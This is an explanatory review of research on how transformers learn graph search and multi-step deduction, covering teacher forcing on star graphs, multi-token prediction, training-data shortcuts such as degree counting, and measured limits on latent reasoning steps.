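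At least one kind of transformer can learn the task despite teacher forcing. An encoder-decoder model, which reads the prompt without a causal mask but is trained to write the answer with teacher forcing, succeeded in 45% of runs with three arms and two extra copies of each graph. With four arms, a larger version succeeded in one of ten runs, and with five arms no run succeeded.

Frydenlund also proved that decoder-only models can express a solution. The proof uses programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One of them, for models without a causal mask, needs a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the arm length. This program stores intermediate results at the markers between edges, much as the tree model uses register tokens.

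### Too much help with the answer

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund then found several ways to teach the task to decoder-only models. The models had eight layers and trained on 100 million examples, with new graphs throughout. Standard training still failed in all five runs at every graph size tested, even with only nine nodes, so the failure isn't simply due to a small training set.

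Frydenlund attributes it to "adulterated" supervision, meaning that the training provides so much of the answer that the rest no longer teaches the model to search. On this view, the remedy is to give the model easier versions of the same search, and blocking the shortcut is only one way to do this. In the five-arm example, there are at least three ways:

- Hide 64 and 9 when the model has to predict 45. It can no longer follow an edge from the previous node, but one look-up back from 23 gives the answer.
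- Use 9 as the goal in some examples. Finding 64 then takes one look-up instead of three.
- Mix in graphs with shorter arms.

All three methods made the task learnable on small graphs. With randomly hidden tokens, four of five runs succeeded on graphs with five arms of five nodes. The second and third methods leave the shortcut fully available, since the model still sees the correct previous node at every step. Their success is good evidence that the lack of easier problems contributes more to the failure than the shortcut does.

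The causal mask also contributes to the difficulty. When Frydenlund mixed edges from different arms but kept each arm's own edges in order, three of five runs succeeded on the five-arm graph without any other change.

None of these methods worked reliably on larger graphs. With hidden tokens, two of five runs succeeded on graphs with two arms of nine nodes, and none succeeded with three such arms. The methods' success also depends on other settings. Varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs when the training set was fixed, there were 100 labels and the goal came after the graph, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. These settings may explain why an earlier group had tried varied goals without success.

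Models seem to struggle more with chaining several look-ups in one forward pass than with choosing an arm. Frydenlund asked models to write down the first and last node of every arm, sorted by label, before the answer. This doesn't require choosing between branches. For an arm that starts with 3 and ends with 91, the model only has to follow edges from 3 until it reaches 91. Models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They learned to list the nodes at one end of the arms in order, but not to match them with the nodes at the other end.

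Frydenlund explains the success of Saparov and colleagues' models on path-star graphs the same way, arguing that their training included graphs of varied shapes and sizes. But those models also had no causal mask and trained on nearly nine times as many examples as Frydenlund's, so the comparison doesn't show that the varied graphs caused their success.

### Predicting several nodes at once

Another way to provide easier problems is to train the model to predict several future tokens from the same position. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, gave a transformer k output heads, which are separate final layers on top of a shared network (not attention heads). Head m predicts the token m places ahead, and the loss at position t is the average over the heads:

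$$\ell_t = -\frac{\log P_1(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) + \dots + \log P_k(x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t})}{k}$$

Teacher forcing stays in place, and k = 1 is ordinary next-token training. After training, the model writes its answer with the first head only, one token at a time. In the five-arm example with k = 3, the heads have these tasks after the start, 50:

| Output head | Node to predict | Look-ups back from the goal |
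|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 45 | 1 |

The third head can learn to predict its node with one look-up, and because the heads share the layers below, the other two can use what those layers learn. Frydenlund gives a similar explanation for training objectives that include future tokens.

Huang and colleagues tested this on graphs with five arms of five nodes, using an eight-layer decoder-only model with 25 million parameters and a million training examples. Next-token training gave 97% accuracy on the training graphs but 20% on new ones, while three-token prediction gave 100% on both. On two-arm graphs, predicting one additional token was enough to reach 100%, while next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used.

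Both versions run the same network in the same way after training. So the comparison, together with the RASP proof, shows that the layers could carry out the computation but next-token training failed to find suitable weights.

The models' attention patterns also differed when choosing the first node. The model with three-token prediction attended strongly to the goal, mostly in layers 3 and 4, while the other attended mainly to the start, in layers 7 and 8. The attention to the goal fits a backward search, but Huang and colleagues did not intervene on the trained network to confirm it.

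They did analyse how training proceeds in a much simpler model with two layers. Take the arms 1→2→3 and 1→4→5, with 3 as the goal. The prompt ends with the goal and then the start, so the last two tokens are 3 and 1. The model can find node 2 in two steps:

1. In layer 1, every position copies the token before it. The final position receives the goal, 3, and the target of the edge 2→3 receives its source, 2.
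2. In layer 2, the final position finds the edge that ends in 3 and copies its source, 2.

These are the same steps as the tree model's edge copying and its first deduction head. But at the start of training, layer 2 attends equally to all positions. To make node 2 more likely, next-token training pushes layer 1 to attend to places where node 2 might be. The token just before the final position is always the goal, never node 2, so training weakens attention to it, which is the opposite of what step 1 requires. With two-token prediction, a second output head reads directly from layer 1 and must predict node 3. This token is always in the same place, so layer 1 learns to copy it, and layer 2 can then learn the look-up.

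The proof relies on a heavily simplified model. Many of the weights are fixed, the two layers are trained one after the other, and the output heads read from different layers, whereas the heads of the larger models share all the layers below them. Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected ordinary training to succeed when only one node lies between the start and the goal, which is the smallest case and the one the proof covers. The failure in this case may therefore be partly a product of the simplified model.

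### Comparing the remedies

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tests a method that trains a model to predict its own next internal vector as well as the next token. The paper uses Bachmann and Nagarajan's original setting, with a fixed set of 200,000 examples and 100 labels. Two competing methods did worse there than in the studies that introduced them, where the model received new graphs in every batch. The paper attributes the gap to this difference in data. It gives evidence that predicting internal vectors helps models find general solutions, but calls that evidence "not conclusive".

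For graphs with five arms of five nodes, three studies compared a standard and a changed method under otherwise similar conditions:

| Study | Change | Measure | Standard | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan, GPT-2 Large | earlier answer tokens withheld | correct paths | 19.4% | 99.0% |
| *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* | some earlier tokens hidden | successful runs | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
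| Huang and colleagues | three tokens predicted at once | correct paths | 20% | 100% |

### Why the tree model learned

Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model learned from next-token training, although it had several of the features that might explain the failure on star graphs. The model was small, used a causal mask and was trained on a fixed dataset. Its input listed the edges in random order and gave the goal after the graph. Having only as many labels as nodes might have helped it, but Frydenlund's decoder-only models failed on star graphs under that condition too.

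The more important difference is probably that tree problems include shorter searches, because each move takes one look-up fewer than the one before. In the six-node tree from the introduction, the model still has to choose between 4 and 5 after moving to node 2. It can't make that choice just by following an edge from node 2, so this token also helps teach the search. Path lengths also vary, so in some trees even the first move takes only one or two look-ups. A star whose arms all have the same length provides neither kind of easier problem. The numbering bias in the published trees may also have made learning easier.

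Huang and colleagues partly tested the effect of branching by training models on small binary trees in which every node before the end of the path has two children. Next-token training began to work, and accuracy rose with more data and larger models, although multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. They caution that with enough data, a model could have memorized all the possible problems. Branching also both blocks the shortcut and adds shorter searches, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

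Frydenlund trained models on stars whose arms split into branches, then tested them on ordinary stars. The models learned to solve small stars if only one next node was correct at each split in the training graphs, even though training directly on ordinary stars had failed. When several were correct, training mostly failed, perhaps because the model learned to spread its predictions evenly over the branches, as failed models do at the centre of a star.

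These results make it plausible that the tree model succeeds because its searches are shorter, but no one has tested this explanation on that model. One test would be to retrain the model on trees with a fixed path length and branches only at the root. If the explanation is right, the model should have much more trouble with the first move.

### Beyond stars

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that next-token training has the same weakness wherever a model must decide a later part of the text before an earlier one, but they have not tested this. Their example is a story in which a friend's apparent betrayal makes sense only after a later revelation. A model could learn to write the revelation from the betrayal before it, without learning to plan the betrayal. In an experiment on three-digit addition, teacherless training needed less data than standard training but more than training with the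 digits of the answer reversed.

Frydenlund is sceptical of the broader claim, because small changes can make the star task learnable and more complex tasks probably already contain easier subproblems. Huang and colleagues' results on other tasks are mixed. On logic puzzles that ask for true or false values satisfying 45 clauses, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token prediction. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

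## How training data decides between an algorithm and a shortcut

Next-token training clearly failed on star graphs, because accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance. A shortcut is harder to notice when it also works on new problems. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed this for propositional logic by drawing two samples from the same set of possible problems and training a model on each. Both models did almost perfectly on new problems from their own sample and much worse on problems from the other.

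### Two samples of the same problems

Each problem lists facts and rules about a person called Alice, and the task is to decide whether a further statement follows. The rules have one to three premises and use arbitrary adjectives, as in "If elegant and tender, then homely". A problem has 5 to 30 different statements and requires at most six rounds of forward chaining.

The model was BERT, a pretrained transformer with 12 layers and no causal mask. Zhang and colleagues constructed weights by hand that let BERT solve every problem of up to ten rounds, so a lack of layers can't explain its failures.

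Drawing problems uniformly would have given them a poor training set, since over 99.99% of the possible problems have the maximum of 30 statements and 120 rules. They used two other schemes:

- **Rule-priority sampling** first draws the number of statements, facts and rules, then picks the facts and rules at random. Forward chaining determines whether the query follows.
- **Label-priority sampling** first decides which statements are true, then adds only rules that agree with this. If A is true and X is false, the rule A→X can't appear. To make every true statement provable, the program arranges the statements in layers and derives each one from true statements in the layer below.

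Either scheme can produce any problem in the set, but with different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues generated 80,000 problems for each depth (the number of rounds required) under each scheme. The results are percentages of correct answers:

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
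| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both samples together did not solve the problem. The resulting model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on a variant of label-priority sampling that gave statements more alternative proofs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This fits the model trained on label-priority problems well. On the other sample, that model fails even at one round of deduction, and its accuracy rises again at greater depths, which would be unexpected from a step-by-step procedure. The conclusion is less clear for the other model, which still answers 96% of label-priority problems correctly at depth 3. It may have learned a procedure that works for a few rounds and used cues for the rest.

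### Cues in the number of rules

One such cue is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a query is more likely to follow when there are many rules. The query followed in 49.9% of rule-priority problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. A second cue is the number of facts, since a query is also more likely to follow when there are more of them. A third is the average number of statements per rule, because a rule with three premises is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

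To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues discarded examples until "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. The original rule-priority model scored 88.3% at depth 6 on the balanced problems, down from 95.5%. A new model trained on balanced problems scored 68.1% on the label-priority sample, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

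They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the first drop. This claim is probably too strong, because balancing also makes false queries with many rules more common, and these might be harder for a model that follows rules imperfectly. The improvement on the other sample is better evidence that the cue had interfered with learning.

Removing all the cues this way is impractical because they reinforce one another. If a share p of problems with a certain combination of cues is true, balancing them means keeping only a share 2(1 − p), so the original sample has to be 1/(2(1 − p)) times as large:

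| Known about the problem | Share true | Required oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| and 2.65 to 2.75 statements per rule | 97.5% | 20 times |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

The average in the second row counts each fact as a rule with one statement. Other combinations can be even more lopsided, and some cues may be too complicated for researchers to identify.

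### Random graphs, chains and cliques

Ye, Fu, Jia and Sharan found a similar failure on graphs and worked out which property of the training data causes it (*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, October 2025, revised February 2026). The task is to find all pairs of connected nodes in an undirected graph.

The input is the adjacency matrix A, again with 1s on the diagonal. Each node has its own token, which contains that node's row. The output is another matrix that shows whether a path joins each pair of nodes.

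Standard two-layer transformers were trained on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes, seeing each graph only once. Each possible edge was present with a probability of 8%. On new random graphs, the models got nearly every complete matrix right. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other), their score fell to nearly zero. A single wrong pair makes the whole graph count as wrong, so the models may still have classified many of the pairs correctly. Neither different training settings nor additional layers fixed the failure.

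### Why each layer triples the distance

To analyse this, Ye and colleagues used a simplified model called the Disentangled Transformer. Each layer appends its output to the node's vector instead of adding it, so earlier results remain separate. There are no MLPs, and the attention scores don't have to sum to 1:

$$h_\ell = \left[\,h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(h_{\ell-1}W_\ell h_{\ell-1}^{T}\right)h_{\ell-1}\right]$$

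Here n is the number of nodes, h has one row for each node, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The first h contains A and the identity matrix, which gives each node a label. We can think of each row as a record of the nodes that its node is known to reach.

If W is the identity matrix, the product inside ReLU is positive whenever two nodes' records overlap, so each node copies the records of all nodes whose records overlap with its own. If records cover a distance of m, two overlapping records can belong to nodes 2m apart, and the copied record extends m further, for a total of 3m. In matrix terms, multiplying three copies of Aᵐ gives A³ᵐ. Repeated squaring covers only 2m because each node copies only from nodes already in its record.

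For a chain of ten nodes, 1–2–3–…–10, node 1 reaches the other end after two layers:

| | Distance covered | Record of node 1 | Farthest overlapping record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1–2 | node 3, with 2–4 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 1–4 | node 7, with 4–10 |
| After layer 2 | 9 | 1–10 | |

A model with L layers can therefore solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L. Ye and colleagues call 3^L the model's capacity. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart, so a two-layer model could in principle solve the two separate chains exactly.

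They also proved a matching limit. If no weight is negative and the graph can have at least (7/3)·3^L + 2 nodes, there is always a graph of diameter 3^L + 1 that the model gets wrong. The proof considers two cases:

1. Some layer links two unconnected nodes in at least one graph. The error depends on a limited number of nodes, so one can build a graph that contains them and, separately, a path of length 3^L + 1. With no negative weights, nothing later can cancel the error.
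2. No layer ever makes such a link. In that case, information can travel at most three times as far with each layer, and the model misses the two ends of the long path.

The proof doesn't cover models with negative weights, which might overestimate connections in one layer and correct them in the next. In experiments that allowed negative weights, simplified models with two and three layers were still at least 99% accurate on connected pairs only up to distances of 9 and 27, respectively. The standard two-layer transformer also became unreliable beyond 9. These results support the limit for models that ordinary training finds, but they don't rule out weights that would exceed it.

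### Matching records and counting edges

Relabelling the nodes of a graph should change the labels in the answer and nothing else. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer of the simplified model treats relabelled nodes this way, and no weight is negative, its weights consist of blocks of the form

$$W = a\,I + b\,J$$

where I is the identity matrix and J has a 1 in every position. The reason is that a block unaffected by relabelling can have only two different values, one on the diagonal and one everywhere else. For two nodes with records xᵢ and xⱼ, a block contributes the following to their attention score:

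$$s_{ij} = a\,(x_i \cdot x_j) + b\,\Big(\sum_k x_{ik}\Big)\Big(\sum_k x_{jk}\Big)$$

The term with a measures how much the two records overlap, and over several layers it computes the powers of A. The term with b multiplies the two records' totals, regardless of which nodes are in them. In the first layer, the total for a node's row of A is its degree (the number of its edges) plus one for the node itself. This term therefore predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many edges.

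That is often a good guess on random graphs, where nodes with many edges tend to belong to the same large component. But consider a graph with two separate triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, and a chain, 7–8–9–10:

| Pair | Connected? | Entries in common | Product of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 1 and 4 | no | 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 7 and 9 | yes | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 7 and 10 | yes | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

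No threshold on the product gives the right answers, because any threshold low enough to accept nodes 7 and 10 also accepts nodes 1 and 4, which have no path between them. Matching records solves all four cases with one layer. Nodes 7 and 10 have no entries in common at first, but node 7 copies node 9's record, which contains 10.

Ye and colleagues did not impose the two-part form when they trained the simplified model, but its weights still came close to that form. A one-layer model trained on unrestricted eight-node graphs kept a mixture of both parts. The analysis applies less directly to standard transformers, whose weights they did not split in this way. They did find that these models also treated relabelled graphs almost identically.

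### How graphs beyond capacity strengthen the shortcut

Whether training strengthens the degree-counting part depends on two opposing effects. If Dᵢⱼ is how much a small increase in b would raise the score of nodes i and j, the loss changes in proportion to

$$\sum_{\text{unconnected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-\varphi_{ij}}{\varphi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}$$

averaged over the training graphs. φᵢⱼ is the probability the model currently gives to the pair being connected. If the result is negative, increasing b reduces the loss, so training increases it.

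A connected pair to which the model gives a probability of 90% has a weight of only 0.11 in the second sum. A connected pair at 1% has a weight of 99 and can outweigh dozens of unconnected pairs for which counting degrees gives the wrong answer. Early in training, many connected pairs have low probabilities, and both parts of the model grow. Then, as matching learns the pairs within its reach, their weights shrink.

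Pairs beyond capacity keep their large weights because matching can't reach them, however strong it becomes. Counting degrees is the only way to raise their scores, so a connected graph with a diameter above 3^L always favours the shortcut. In the one-layer experiment, the first phase lasted about 200 of the 10,000 steps, and the data determined what happened afterwards.

By the theorem about this second phase, b falls to zero if the penalty from unconnected pairs exceeds the reward from connected ones. The theorem doesn't prove that graphs within capacity always meet this condition, so the case for restricting the data to such graphs also depends on experiments.

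### Restricting the training data

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose training only on graphs whose diameter is at most 3^L. For a one-layer model, which has a capacity of 3, doing this with eight-node graphs made the matching part account for nearly all of the model's weights. For standard two-layer transformers, they removed the 20-node graphs with diameters above 9 and otherwise repeated the original training. The model then generalized to the two separate chains, where it had previously failed, and did better on the two cliques.

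Excluding these graphs is much simpler than trying to balance the data to remove every cue. Degree still predicts connectivity in the remaining graphs, but the model no longer needs it for any of them. Because the comparison keeps the architecture fixed, it is good evidence that the excluded graphs contributed to the failure.

Removing too many graphs is harmful as well. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer models with three different limits on the diameter, then tested them on pairs of chains:

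| Largest diameter in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | worked on chains of length 2 but not 3 |
| 3 (the capacity) | worked on both |
| 4 | struggled on both |

The model with the lowest limit did not extend its method to longer paths, even though one layer was enough to handle them. Saparov and colleagues' path-finding model had a similar problem when they trained it only on lookaheads of up to 12.

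The training data doesn't have to exclude every graph beyond the model's capacity. When Ye and colleagues mixed in a small share of such graphs, the simplified model still solved the two chains perfectly, as long as matching made up more than about 90% of its weights by their measure. The shortcut can therefore remain in the weights without affecting the answers.

Capacity doesn't explain every failure. A three-layer model has a capacity of 27, more than the diameter of any 20-node graph, yet adding layers did not help in the original experiment. Ye and colleagues point to the need for training graphs at capacity, and 20-node graphs are too small for that with three layers. But in their one-layer test, the model trained below capacity still handled chains of the lengths it had seen. A deeper model should therefore be able to learn distances of up to 9 from ordinary random graphs, unless long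 paths were too rare in them.

Zhang and colleagues' results raise the same difficulty. All their problems required at most six rounds, and BERT could express ten, but the model still learned cues. Keeping problems within a model's capacity therefore seems to help but not to be enough. The trained model's practical limit may be lower than the theoretical one, or a cue may be easier to learn than the procedure.

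### From matrices to edge lists

All of Ye and colleagues' experiments use adjacency matrices, while language models receive graphs as text, so the exact figure of 3^L is unlikely to carry over. An adjacency matrix gives each node a complete list of its neighbours in one place. An edge list spreads the neighbours over many tokens, and the tree model needed its first layer just to join the two ends of each edge. A causal mask, which even the standard transformers in these experiments lacked, would add further restrictions. Those transformers also used ReLU attention, which can ignore unrelated nodes completely, whereas softmax attention gives every visible token at least a little weight.

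Matching records also works as described only when paths run in both directions. If the edges are 1→2 and 3→2, the records of nodes 1 and 3 both contain node 2, but neither node can reach the other. A model for directed graphs could avoid this by also recording which nodes lead to each node, but the theorem doesn't cover that method. Nor is the bound relevant when the prompt names only two nodes and the model must have learned the graph in training, as in the experiments by Roy and Saparov.

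The shortcut also works on edge lists, where a node's degree is the number of times its label appears. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of 24 random edges between 24 nodes and asked whether two nodes were connected. It exceeded 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, which they attribute to shortcuts such as degree. The models had great trouble learning their cycle task, which removes this cue by giving every node exactly two edges.

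As on star graphs, excluding a shortcut doesn't seem to be enough if the data contains no easier examples to learn from. In the cycle task, the model receives only one answer per graph, and that answer is never about a short path. Ye and colleagues' models receive the answer for every pair of nodes, so even a graph with long paths also provides many short ones to learn from. This difference may matter as much as the input format.

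Large language models once showed a similar weakness. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced the NLGraph benchmark in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* and mainly tested text-davinci-003, a model from the GPT-3 family, on graphs described in English. Its accuracy on connectivity was more than 40% lower for special sets of chains and cliques than for the general problems, and the researchers suspected that it was counting how often the prompt mentioned each node. The models were already pretrained, so the result doesn't show which training data led to this weakness.

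To test most directly whether the remedy works for text, researchers could train a decoder-only model on edge lists and measure the distance at which it becomes unreliable. They could then retrain it without graphs beyond that distance and test it on separate chains and cliques. To find out whether the answers for all pairs matter, they could repeat the experiment with only one question per graph.

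## Measured limits on hidden reasoning steps

Several groups have lengthened problems until a model fails, to measure how many steps it can carry out inside a forward pass (latent steps). *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) reports limits of three to seven steps on star graphs, even for large language models. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer models managed 20. The difference seems to come mostly from what the training data makes it possible to learn.

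### Stars with a single arm length

Xu and colleagues used path-star graphs with k arms of m edges each, and trained each model on a single value of m. The model outputs only the first node on the path to the goal, so training doesn't reward it for following the rest of the path or include easier versions of the search. The edges are shuffled and the node labels are random, so the model can identify the right arm only from the connections between nodes.

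They use m for the number of latent steps. The path 50→64→9→45→23 in the earlier example has m = 4, although finding node 64 takes only three look-ups back from the goal. Their figures are therefore one higher than the number of look-ups but match Saparov and colleagues' lookahead, which on a star graph equals the arm length.

Guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer arms, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

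$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. Each model was tested with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms, and counted as capable of m steps if it beat guessing at a significance level of 10⁻⁵ for at least one of these numbers of arms. With ten arms and 100 test problems, passing requires at least 26 correct answers, compared with about 10 from guessing. The criterion detects the first signs of ability, so a model can pass and still get most answers wrong.

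| Model | Training | Most steps above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

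OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues gave it examples instead and switched off its hidden reasoning. The small transformer's result is consistent with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, because the shortest arms they tested had four edges.

Larger models handled additional arms better than longer ones. Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved three-step problems with ten arms, which the small transformer could not solve, but neither model solved four-step problems.

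The models first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which is right one time in k. They then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or stayed at chance on new graphs. This would be expected if a partly correct chain of look-ups earns no credit.

The exact ceiling is less certain. At five steps, Qwen3-32B succeeded with four and five arms but failed with two, three and ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. Since two arms should be no harder than five, success probably depends partly on luck in training, and repeated runs might raise the ceiling. The largest models also had the fewest training examples, so the table may understate the benefit of scale. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might help, but doubt that data alone would remove such an abrupt failure.

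GPT-5.4's skill declined more gradually. With examples in the prompt, it averaged 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. Without examples, its measured limit was five steps, but its skill at six still averaged 0.19, about six standard deviations above guessing over all 500 problems of that length. Testing each number of arms separately on 100 problems can therefore underestimate the limit.

### Discovering a method and carrying it out

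Xu and colleagues distinguish between discovering a method from final answers alone and executing it once learned. To separate the two, they took models trained on the longest arms those models could learn and tested them on arms of up to ten edges.

Qwen3-32B, trained on five-step problems, still did better than chance at eight steps. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance. The same network can thus solve problems that it fails to learn from directly, which is strong evidence that discovery is the bottleneck at these lengths. Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the overall limit for execution, but they also write that GPT-4o exceeded its training length by four steps, which would make the limit nine.

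A lack of layers doesn't explain the small transformer's failure at four steps either. After one layer of preparation, its other seven layers could each do one look-up, which is enough for an arm of eight edges. Versions with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four steps.

Teaching the method explicitly helped much more. When the training answers included the nodes from the goal back to the start, pretrained models learned to solve 20-step problems within about 20 training updates. They wrote the nodes out, so this doesn't show that they could search that far in one forward pass. Xu and colleagues also trained the small transformer to write the backward path, then gradually removed nodes from its output. It could then solve six-step problems in a single pass, though only on graphs with two arms.

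It is less clear what limits a model that has already learned the method. On arms longer than those in training, wrong answers often lay on the correct arm but too close to the goal, such as 9 instead of 64. These made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models trace the path backwards but run out of steps.

However, that model's errors have a simpler explanation. It trained only on arms with three edges, where stepping back two nodes from the goal always gives the right answer. It may have learned to take exactly two steps instead of continuing until it reaches the start. The models trained on longer arms also solved shorter ones, so they are unlikely to have learned a fixed number of steps.

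The small transformer's attention is also consistent with a backward search. On graphs with three to five arms, the model that solved three-step problems concentrated its attention on the correct path, starting near the goal in early layers and moving towards the start in later ones. This pattern did not appear with two arms. Xu and colleagues did not intervene on the network to check whether it depends on these steps.

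### More layers for implicit deduction

Additional layers can help when the training also teaches the steps. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, models with up to 128 layers decide whether a query follows from a set of Horn clauses. The models trained on rule-priority problems that take up to six rounds of forward chaining. The main test used label-priority problems, which are sampled differently and take up to 12 rounds.

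The training includes what the paper calls a corrective objective. Each problem has two continuations, a direct answer and a written derivation, and the model learns to produce both. The attention mask lets each continuation read the problem but not the other one:

```
                 → direct answer: provable
facts, rules, query
                 → written steps: A, B; so C; so D; provable
```

The model can't copy the direct answer from the derivation, but it computes both with the same layers. If those layers learn to apply rules for the derivation, they can also apply them for the direct answer.

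In eight-layer models, the corrective objective raised direct-answer accuracy on label-priority problems of up to six rounds by an average of 19 percentage points. Splitting the two continuations into separate training examples worked about as well. In that comparison, models scored 85.7% with the combined format, 85.3% with separate examples and 65.6% with direct answers alone. The improvement therefore comes from the written derivations rather than the combined format.

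The experiments also included pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, intended to make cues such as the number of rules useless. These pairs raised accuracy on label-priority problems by 7 points with the corrective objective, but lowered accuracy on new rule-priority problems by about 28 points without it. As with star graphs, blocking shortcuts did not lead the models to the general method when they were trained only on final answers.

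The benefit of additional layers also depended on the corrective objective, at least in very small models. On label-priority problems that take two rounds, average accuracy was:

| Training | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 53% | 56% |
| With the corrective objective | 55% | 71% |

With this objective, increasing the number of layers from 8 to 128 made direct answers as accurate as written reasoning on problems of up to six rounds and 30 statements. Beyond six rounds, written reasoning remained more accurate. On problems with 7 to 12 rounds, an eight-layer model was right 62.7% of the time when it answered directly and 87.1% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with about 50% for guessing.

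Eight-layer models scored only about 62% on six-round label-priority problems, although eight layers should be enough for six rounds if each layer performs one. Doubling the length of the models' vectors raised the score to 63%. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* describes the number of layers needed in practice as essentially exponential and offers no firm explanation.

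Models were also less accurate when rules had more premises. On six-round rule-priority problems, four-layer models were right 92% of the time if every rule had one premise and 60% if every rule had three. For problems with δ rounds, a probe on an eight-layer model could read off the answer after roughly log₂ δ layers if rules had one premise, but only after about δ layers if they had three. This suggests that the model joins single-premise rules in a way that resembles path merging and otherwise applies about one round per layer. The probe does not show how the model reaches the answer, and its results may reflect a mixture of both methods.

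Pretrained models without this training did much worse. Open models with about 30 billion parameters fell to chance on label-priority problems of two or more rounds when they had to answer directly. One of them, Qwen3-30B, was right more than 90% of the time when it could write out its steps.

### Chaining facts from memory

A third kind of experiment stores the facts in the model's weights. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 500 people and 20 relations between them, then trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch. The training text contained every individual fact, such as who Jennifer's instructor is, and questions that combine facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They then tested the model on new combinations. A question with k relations requires k hops, and the people between the first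 and the last are its intermediate entities.

The model reached almost perfect accuracy on two, three and four hops, but longer questions required far more training examples:

| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest training set that worked | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

With half as many examples, accuracy was 4.9% on three hops and 6.3% on four. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. Results for only two, three and four hops are weak evidence for an exact growth rate, especially since the researchers didn't try a smaller training set for two hops. The number of examples needed clearly increased with more hops, although it was a shrinking share of the possible questions.

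This increase seems to come mainly from the number of possible relation combinations, rather than the number of steps. When Yao and colleagues kept the first two relations the same in every four-hop question, 20,000 examples were enough. The model still had to combine four facts, but the number of possible relation combinations fell from 160,000 to 400.

Training on two-hop questions first and adding longer ones in stages cut the number of training examples needed for four-hop questions from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing all lengths from the start helped much less, but Saparov and colleagues' models learned well from a mixture on graphs.

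To find out how the model answers, Yao and colleagues replaced the vector at the final position with one from a question that differed in a single intermediate entity. Changing the first entity had the largest effect in layer 1, changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities had an effect in deeper layers. The model therefore looks up one fact after another as the vector passes through its layers.

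They also proved that the number of layers must grow with k:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d the length of the vectors and H the number of heads. The proof relies on the relations coming before the person's name, so the computation at their positions can't depend on whom the question is about. The final positions get information about the relations only through attention, which can deliver a limited number of bits. The proof also assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the name.

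This bound is far too weak to explain the measured results. With 768 numbers per vector, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, it requires a second layer only for questions with more than about 1.2 million hops. It also applies only if k is smaller than the number of entities. The patching results are better evidence about how this model uses its layers, but they don't rule out another arrangement that could do the task with fewer layers.

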